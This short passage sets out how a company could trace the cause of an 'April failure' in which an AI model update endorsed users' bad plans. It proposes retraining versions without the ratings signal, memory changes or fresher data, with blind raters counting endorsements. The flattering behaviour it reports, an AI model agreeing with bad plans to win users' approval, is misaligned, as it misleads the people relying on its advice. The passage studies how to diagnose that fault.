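To find the cause of the April failure, a company could retrain the full update, along with one version without the ratings signal, one without the memory changes and one without the fresher data. Raters who never see users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings could then read each version's answers to prompts in which a user proposes a bad plan, and count how often it endorses the plan. If no single removal prevented the fault, the company would have to remove the changes in pairs, which takes three more runs. A company that has already withdrawn a faulty model has little commercial reason to pay to train models it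 will never release.
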